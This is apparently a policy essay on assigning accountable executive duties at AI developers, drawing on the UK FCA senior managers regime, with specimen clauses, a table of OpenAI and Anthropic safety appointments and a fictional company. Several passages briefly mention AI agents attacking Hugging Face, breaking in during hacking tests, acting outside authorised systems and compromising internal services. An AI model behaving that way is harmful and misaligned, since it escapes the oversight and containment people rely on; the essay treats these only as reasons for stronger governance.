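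OpenAI plans to clarify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. This would address much of what went wrong in June and July, provided OpenAI names individuals as well as teams.

### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration and is not taken from any law or company policy. Its time limits are placeholders, except for the 60 days in paragraph 9, which follow the Code. Paragraphs 1 to 7 describe the incident manager's duty, and paragraphs 8 and 9 the reviewer's.

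1. The incident manager classifies every suspected incident and near miss, coordinates the response, tells those harmed and notifies the authorities.
2. The duty covers unreleased models, training runs and tests, including tests by contractors. If anyone discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent, she must check within two days whether the company's agents could be responsible.
3. Staff must tell her within 12 hours of any sign that a model has acted outside its authorised systems. The company becomes aware of an incident when she learns of it, or 24 hours after an employee or contractor records it, whichever comes first.
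4. She must treat a doubtful event as serious until the evidence shows otherwise. Only she may downgrade it, with written reasons. She may order any model or run involved to stop, and it may resume only under the security and release duties.
5. She must warn those harmed within three days of the company becoming aware, even if she does not yet have all the facts. She must reach someone who can act and confirm that they have received the warning.
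6. She must sign each report to an authority, send it by the legal deadline, and correct any error within one working day of discovering it. The correction must go to everyone who received the original.
7. She may not manage research, product or security. The company must give her the staff, records and computing power that she needs to search for other victims, and she must record any request it refuses.
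8. The reviewer must have had no part in the decisions under review. She reports to the board committee that oversees risk, sets the scope of her own review, and may order staff to preserve evidence from the first day.
9. The company may record an incident as resolved only when the reviewer has confirmed that the repairs work. She must send her findings to the board and the regulator within 60 days of that confirmation.
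10. Both must keep their records for five years. Neither duty includes running the monitoring systems, judging a model's capabilities or approving its release. The responsibilities map must name the managers who hold those duties.

Paragraph 3 could overwhelm the incident manager with trivial reports, since agents probably test their limits many times a day during training. The regulator would need to let her group similar events and delegate the initial sorting to on-call staff. She should still have to examine a sample of what they dismiss, because they could have dismissed the finding of 27 June.

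## Assigning the duties to research, product and policy leaders

The specimen clauses bar the manager of capability assessments from running research or product and from deciding on release. They also bar the incident manager from running research, product or security. A company with half a dozen senior executives therefore has few ways to assign the duties.

### What each leader controls

The head of research already directs training, so he is the natural person to approve training runs and internal deployment, but he would be approving his own projects. Anthropic acknowledges a similar tension in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which warns that work on reducing risk can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with its commercial priorities. To address the problem of self-approval, the release clause requires the manager of capability assessments to certify the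 evidence. If the head of research also held the assessment duty, he would be certifying evidence to himself.

The head of product controls who can use a released model, through which apps and with which safeguards, and can usually withdraw it fastest. That makes the head of product a good candidate to approve outside access and later changes. But the release clause forbids tying the duty holder's pay to revenue from the model, so a company that won't change how it pays its head of product would have to give the duty to someone else, probably the chief executive. Even without a revenue bonus, the head of product hears every day from customers annoyed by a safeguard and almost never from people it has protected, so an honest executive could still gradually loosen safeguards too much.

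The duty to protect model weights and contain running models suits the security chief, who controls networks, permissions and monitoring. She should not also classify incidents, because many will be failures of her own controls.

The head of safety usually manages the people who test models for dangerous abilities, so she should be responsible for capability assessments. Companies may be tempted to give her every other duty with "safety" in its description too. OpenAI came close when it advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks. According to Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, the listing made the holder responsible for, among other things, ensuring that the company develops and deploys AI safely. But under OpenAI's framework, specialists advise the company's leadership, which makes the decisions, so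 a regulator could not fairly hold the head of preparedness to the listing's wording.

Incident response does not suit the head of safety either. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins during Irregular's tests all began in tests of hacking ability, so she would often have to judge how serious a failure in her own testing was. In many companies, that leaves the head of policy or the general counsel to take it on.

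### What a policy head can answer for

A head of policy deals with governments and often supervises what the company tells them, but she does not control any model, test or training run. Two entries on the FCA's list are close to her work. Entry (ff) is responsibility for the firm's compliance with the UK regulatory system. Entry (ee) is responsibility for passing regulators' correspondence to the board and, as appropriate, to the parent companies, and for taking steps to make senior managers aware of regulators' views and actions.

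Entry (ee) is the better model because the task is narrow and easy to check. A regulator can compare the date on its letter with the date the board received it. The duty would also suit American developers, whose foreign offices may hear from a regulator before headquarters does. If the EU's AI Office wrote to a developer's Irish subsidiary with doubts about a test, a local lawyer might send a polite answer without telling the people in California who could change the test. The duty also helps because a policy head who has assured the board that relations with regulators are good has a reason to hold back a critical letter.

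Entry (ff) is too broad to copy. Read literally, it could make a policy head responsible for whether researchers had tested a model properly. The policy head's version should require her to know which rules apply, tell each executive what those rules require, and make sure the company's filings are complete and on time.

The policy head's responsibility is limited by what she can do differently. Suppose a filing states that a safeguard was running in May, but engineers had switched it off in April. A regulator can reasonably ask whether she had the responsible manager confirm the statement. If the safeguard was running and a user got round it, the regulator has little to ask her. Blaming her would take attention away from the manager who ran the safeguard and give the company an incentive to appoint a policy head who was good at taking blame.

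Her signature on a filing still has to mean something. The manager who runs an activity should certify the facts about it, and the policy head should certify that the filing reports them unchanged. Her duty might read as follows, though no law or company policy contains this wording:

1. The holder ensures that every filing to an AI regulator is complete, on time and consistent with what the responsible managers have certified.
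2. She may not alter a certified statement without the written consent of the manager who made it.
3. She must send the board and any parent company a full copy of each regulator's letter that questions the company's conduct, within two working days of its arrival at any office.
4. If she learns that a filing was wrong, she must correct it within five working days, or sooner if another duty requires it.
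5. The duty does not include managing the risks that a filing describes.

She could also be the incident manager, because that duty comes with the power to classify events and order a model stopped. She would answer for the response, which she controls, not for the failure that made it necessary. She would need a deputy who understands the technology. Her main conflict of interest is that incidents embarrass the company in front of the officials she works with, so the rule that doubtful events count as serious is especially important for her.

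### Who has held these posts at OpenAI and Anthropic

A regulator also has to know who holds a duty after the company changes. The record at OpenAI shows how hard this could be.

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Creates a Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry |
| Mid-2024 | Madry moves to another job in the company |
| December 2025 | Advertises for a head of preparedness |
| 3 February 2026 | Announces the appointment of Dylan Scandinaro |
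| 11 July 2026 | Press reports that head of safety Johannes Heidecke is leaving, and that one executive will run both research and safety |
| Late July 2026 | Reportedly divides preparedness work among existing teams |
| 18 August 2026 | Denies disbanding the team and names Saachi Jain as the head of safety to whom its leaders report |

The early history comes from Mint's *'Things to move fast'* and The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness*. Neither article names a head of preparedness between Madry's move and Scandinaro's appointment, although someone may well have led the work. The Hans India describes the post as new in late 2025 but also reports that Scandinaro replaced Madry. A published statement of responsibilities would have shown whether OpenAI had created a new duty or filled an existing post.

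Scandinaro came from Anthropic, and The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to work with him on changes across the company. Within six months, OpenAI had merged safety and research under one executive, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* and Chen (2026) in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, reports that the company later divided up its preparedness work. Scandinaro stayed to work on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

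OpenAI's denial and the press reports may both be largely right. As Constantin notes, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI first named the executive above them in its denial. The changes overlapped with the attack on Hugging Face and its aftermath. There is no public evidence that the changes slowed OpenAI's response, but a regulator investigating the events of July would have had to work out who held which duty in each week.

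The merger also exposes a flaw in the specimen clause on capability assessments, which bars the holder from managing research but lets her report to someone who does. That person could set her pay, cut her budget or replace her, so the clause should require the holder to report directly to the chief executive or the board.

Turnover at OpenAI has extended beyond safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who had run the applications business, had moved to a part-time advisory role, and that the chief operating officer had left. The chief revenue officer was leaving after less than a year. A duty for product releases might also have needed a new holder that year.

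Anthropic's equivalent post has been steadier. The company committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer at the time, held the post for about a year. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would succeed him.

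The present Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to confirm, because the policy's governance section describes the post without naming anyone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* still called Kaplan chief science officer in February 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* listed the "CSO" among those with a veto under the new version, where the policy refers to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan therefore probably still held the post then, but the evidence is indirect and months old.

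Anthropic assigns the duties to a defined post, so they remained in place when McCandlish left it. However, both known holders of the post have also been the company's technology or science chief. Such an executive may not run training from day to day, but he is close enough to it that a regulator should ask whether he does.

### UK rules for a change of holder

The FCA's *SUP 10C.11 Statements of responsibilities*, amended in April 2026, requires a UK financial firm to prepare a revised statement immediately after a significant change in a manager's responsibilities, including one caused by a reorganisation. Adding, removing or reallocating a prescribed responsibility may count as significant, as may the manager taking on another part of the business.

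The firm may submit all outstanding revisions once every six months, sending only the latest version for each manager. If it reverses a change within that period, it does not have to submit either version. Other rules may still require it to tell the FCA about a change sooner.

The UK's "12-week rule" has long let someone without the regulator's approval stand in for an absent senior manager for a limited time. Since only approved managers can hold prescribed responsibilities, a firm may have to transfer those responsibilities to an approved colleague while the stand-in does the rest of the job. Under the 2026 amendments, the firm need not report this temporary transfer to the FCA unless the absence exceeds 12 weeks, but it must still update its own records.

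Updating the internal copy would work well even at a company that reorganises every month, since it takes little time and gives a supervisor a record to request, but the reporting rules would not work well there. If a developer gave the release duty to a new manager in March and took it back in April, and she approved a dangerous model in between, the company might never have to report under the UK approach that she had held the duty. This is tolerable in a bank, where six weeks seldom make much difference, but an AI regulator should require companies to report each change within days and keep every dated version.

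Twelve weeks is also a long time in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 in less than 11 weeks, so a temporary holder could have made all three decisions. A regulator could let a temporary holder stop anything immediately but require the chief executive's signature for any approval.

The FCA's rules also cover handover procedures and material. Handover notes would be valuable at an AI developer, but a manager who resigns to join a rival may lose access to the company's systems the same day. It would therefore be safer for each holder of a responsibility to keep a file of current approvals, the events that would undermine them, unresolved warnings and refused requests for resources. Anthropic must review in its Risk Reports certain decisions to deploy models internally that it has made since the previous report, so a new officer there may have to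 explain her predecessor's decisions.

The FCA has also adapted the list for its own use, although the regime does not formally apply to it. The FCA's *Senior Managers Regime* (2024) marks 12 of 27 prescribed responsibilities as not applicable, including those for stress tests and client assets, and rewords others. It splits the financial crime duty between the chief operating officer, who is responsible for policies and procedures, and an enforcement director, who handles reporting of suspected money laundering. Three of the ten members of the FCA's executive committee held all or part of their jobs on an interim basis, but the document still lists them by name against their responsibilities.

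The exercise shows that a list written for banks can be adapted to a very different organisation. The FCA could decide for itself that a duty was "not applicable", but a developer should not be able to. The FCA's chair is accountable for allocating all the prescribed responsibilities, which is the most useful feature for a company that changes often. An AI developer needs someone with the same duty, who checks each reorganisation before it takes effect. Even the FCA's map inconsistently gives one director's job two different titles.

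### Titles, activities or models

A regulator could attach a duty to a job title, an activity or a model. Titles are the easiest to check, and a successor takes on the duty with the job. But titles work badly when a company abolishes the job, or keeps the title but moves the work to someone else. If the law had assigned capability assessments to OpenAI's "head of preparedness", the duty might have stayed with Scandinaro in July after others had taken over the biological and cyber work.

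If the duty attaches to an activity, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, it stays with that activity whatever the company calls the team doing it. But a reorganisation could then give an executive the duty without her noticing, or despite a conflict of interest. The duty should pass to a new holder only when she has accepted it in writing and someone has checked that she is eligible. Until then, the chief executive should be accountable for it.

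Assigning each model to one executive would leave nobody responsible for a weakness common to all of them, since models share computers, safeguards and test methods. One executive might let an agent use an internal service that another executive's agents had already compromised. A company may also have dozens of unfinished versions, some of which nobody expects to last long enough to need an owner. The arrangement does have the advantage that one executive would follow a model from training to withdrawal and could not blame another department.

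Activities are the best basis for the list of responsibilities. The company should add a register of models showing who approved each one and who can currently withdraw it. This provides most of the benefit of giving each model its own owner, without leaving shared systems unowned.

### Three changes at a fictional developer

Northmere is a fictional developer with six senior executives. Its head of internal audit reviews incidents separately. The company has divided the release duty at the point when someone outside Northmere can first use a model, which access records can verify. It no longer ties the head of product's pay to revenue.

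| Duty | Chief executive | Research | Product | Security | Safety | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release: training and internal use | May overrule a refusal | Holds | – | May stop a run | Certifies evidence; may stop a run | – |
| Release: outside access and later changes | May overrule a refusal | – | Holds | May stop a model | Certifies evidence; may suspend a model | – |
| Capability assessments | – | Lends staff | – | Checks test barriers | Holds | – |
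| Security and containment | – | – | – | Holds | – | – |
| Incident response | – | Finds technical faults | Finds technical faults | Detects and stops | Supplies test records | Holds |

The head of research resigns on a Friday to join a rival. One training run is under way and another is due to start on Tuesday. His deputy can manage the researchers but lacks the regulator's approval to take over his duty.

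None of the obvious replacements is suitable. The head of safety would approve runs on evidence she had certified, and the head of policy might have to classify an incident in a run she had approved. The security chief would approve restarting any run she had stopped. The head of product would control every decision from training to sale. The chief executive therefore takes the duty of approving runs, and the board takes over the power to overrule him.

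Until he accepts it, nobody can approve Tuesday's run, so it has to wait. The security chief and the head of safety can still stop the current run. But if new evidence over the weekend undermines the old approval, no one has the duty to reconsider it. Northmere should have named a substitute in advance.

Two months later, Northmere moves its 30 capability testers into the product department so that they can work more closely with the engineers. Nobody's title changes, and the head of safety still holds the assessment duty on paper. But the head of product now decides what the testers work on and whether they are promoted. He also approves releases, so he effectively controls both the evidence and the decision, while the head of safety would have to certify tests she no longer directs.

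Northmere could keep the testers in the product department for ordinary quality checks, but the head of safety would need her own staff and budget to test for dangerous capabilities. If Northmere insists on moving all the testers to product, she should be able to set their tasks and judge their performance on this work. Attaching the duty only to her title would have hidden her lack of control over the testers, while attaching it only to the activity would have passed it to the head of product, who is not allowed to hold it.

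The third change is a joint product. The research department builds an agent that designs and runs chemistry experiments, and the product department sells it to outside laboratories. The agent runs on the research department's computers even when a customer directs it. The head of product approves outside access, but the head of research believes he can still change the agent because it runs on his department's computers.

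Although two executives approve changes to the same agent, their duties leave a gap. A month after launch, a researcher connects the agent to a new chemical supplier. The researcher regards this as an internal improvement, and the product department never sees it. Northmere's boundary can prevent this only if it applies to the whole agent, including the parts that run inside the company. Once a customer can use the agent, the head of product should approve every change that could affect what it does for customers, and either executive should be able to withdraw the agent. Warnings from customers and from research logs should go to the head of policy, so that she can recognise when they concern the same fault.

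### Co-leads and larger groups

Northmere might replace its head of research with two co-leads. The FCA has this arrangement in enforcement, where two executive directors share responsibility for enforcing regulatory requirements. Each also has separate areas, such as market monitoring for one and intelligence for the other. Several people share some of the FCA's broader responsibilities, including three for its model of supervision, but no two people hold the same prescribed responsibility in its map.

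Co-leads at an AI developer could follow this pattern by sharing the research strategy but each approving training runs for a separate list of models, so that no run needs approval from both. If the company can't decide which co-lead should approve a run, it probably hasn't decided who is in charge of that run.

When a developer is part of a larger group, the executive who controls an activity may work for another company in the group. A laboratory such as Google DeepMind may depend on its parent for computers, security staff or the apps that deliver its models. If the laboratory's security chief cannot order the parent's engineers to shut down a machine, she cannot properly hold the containment duty.

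The FCA has dealt with a small version of this in its own group. It provides its subsidiary, the Payment Systems Regulator, with information technology, finance and internal audit, and the FCA's chief executive is ultimately responsible for ensuring that the subsidiary can always do its job. For regulated firms, the FCA requires a separate statement for each company in which a person is a senior manager. An AI regulator should also require separate statements, and a named manager at the parent wherever the parent controls something essential. Otherwise, a group could give every duty to executives of a subsidiary that owns neither the computers nor the weights.

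### Whether a fixed map slows research

Researchers can fairly object that new ideas do not follow departmental boundaries. A laboratory may form a team around a surprising result, double its size within a month and disband it the next. If each change required a lawyer, a revised statement and a check for conflicts, managers might keep an outdated structure to avoid the paperwork. Small developers would suffer more because a few people each do several jobs.

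There is also a good argument for bringing safety and research together, as OpenAI did. Safety staff inside a research team learn about a model earlier, may influence how it is trained, and do not have to ask for access to it. If the two were strictly separated, safety staff could end up reporting on decisions only after researchers had made them.

Most of this objection concerns maps that show too much detail. The regulator needs to know who holds a few duties, but it has no reason to approve every research team. If Northmere moved 20 researchers from language models to robotics, no duty would pass to another manager, so the map could stay the same. Safety researchers could also join the research department, as long as the manager who judges dangerous capabilities stayed outside it with enough staff of her own.

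Northmere would still face some delays. It could not move its testers into the product department over a weekend, and it might have to postpone a training run when the head of research left. These delays affect only the few changes that alter who can approve or stop a dangerous activity. A company that regularly has to wait for an eligible executive has too few senior people for the models it is building, and a regulator would want to know that before the next release.
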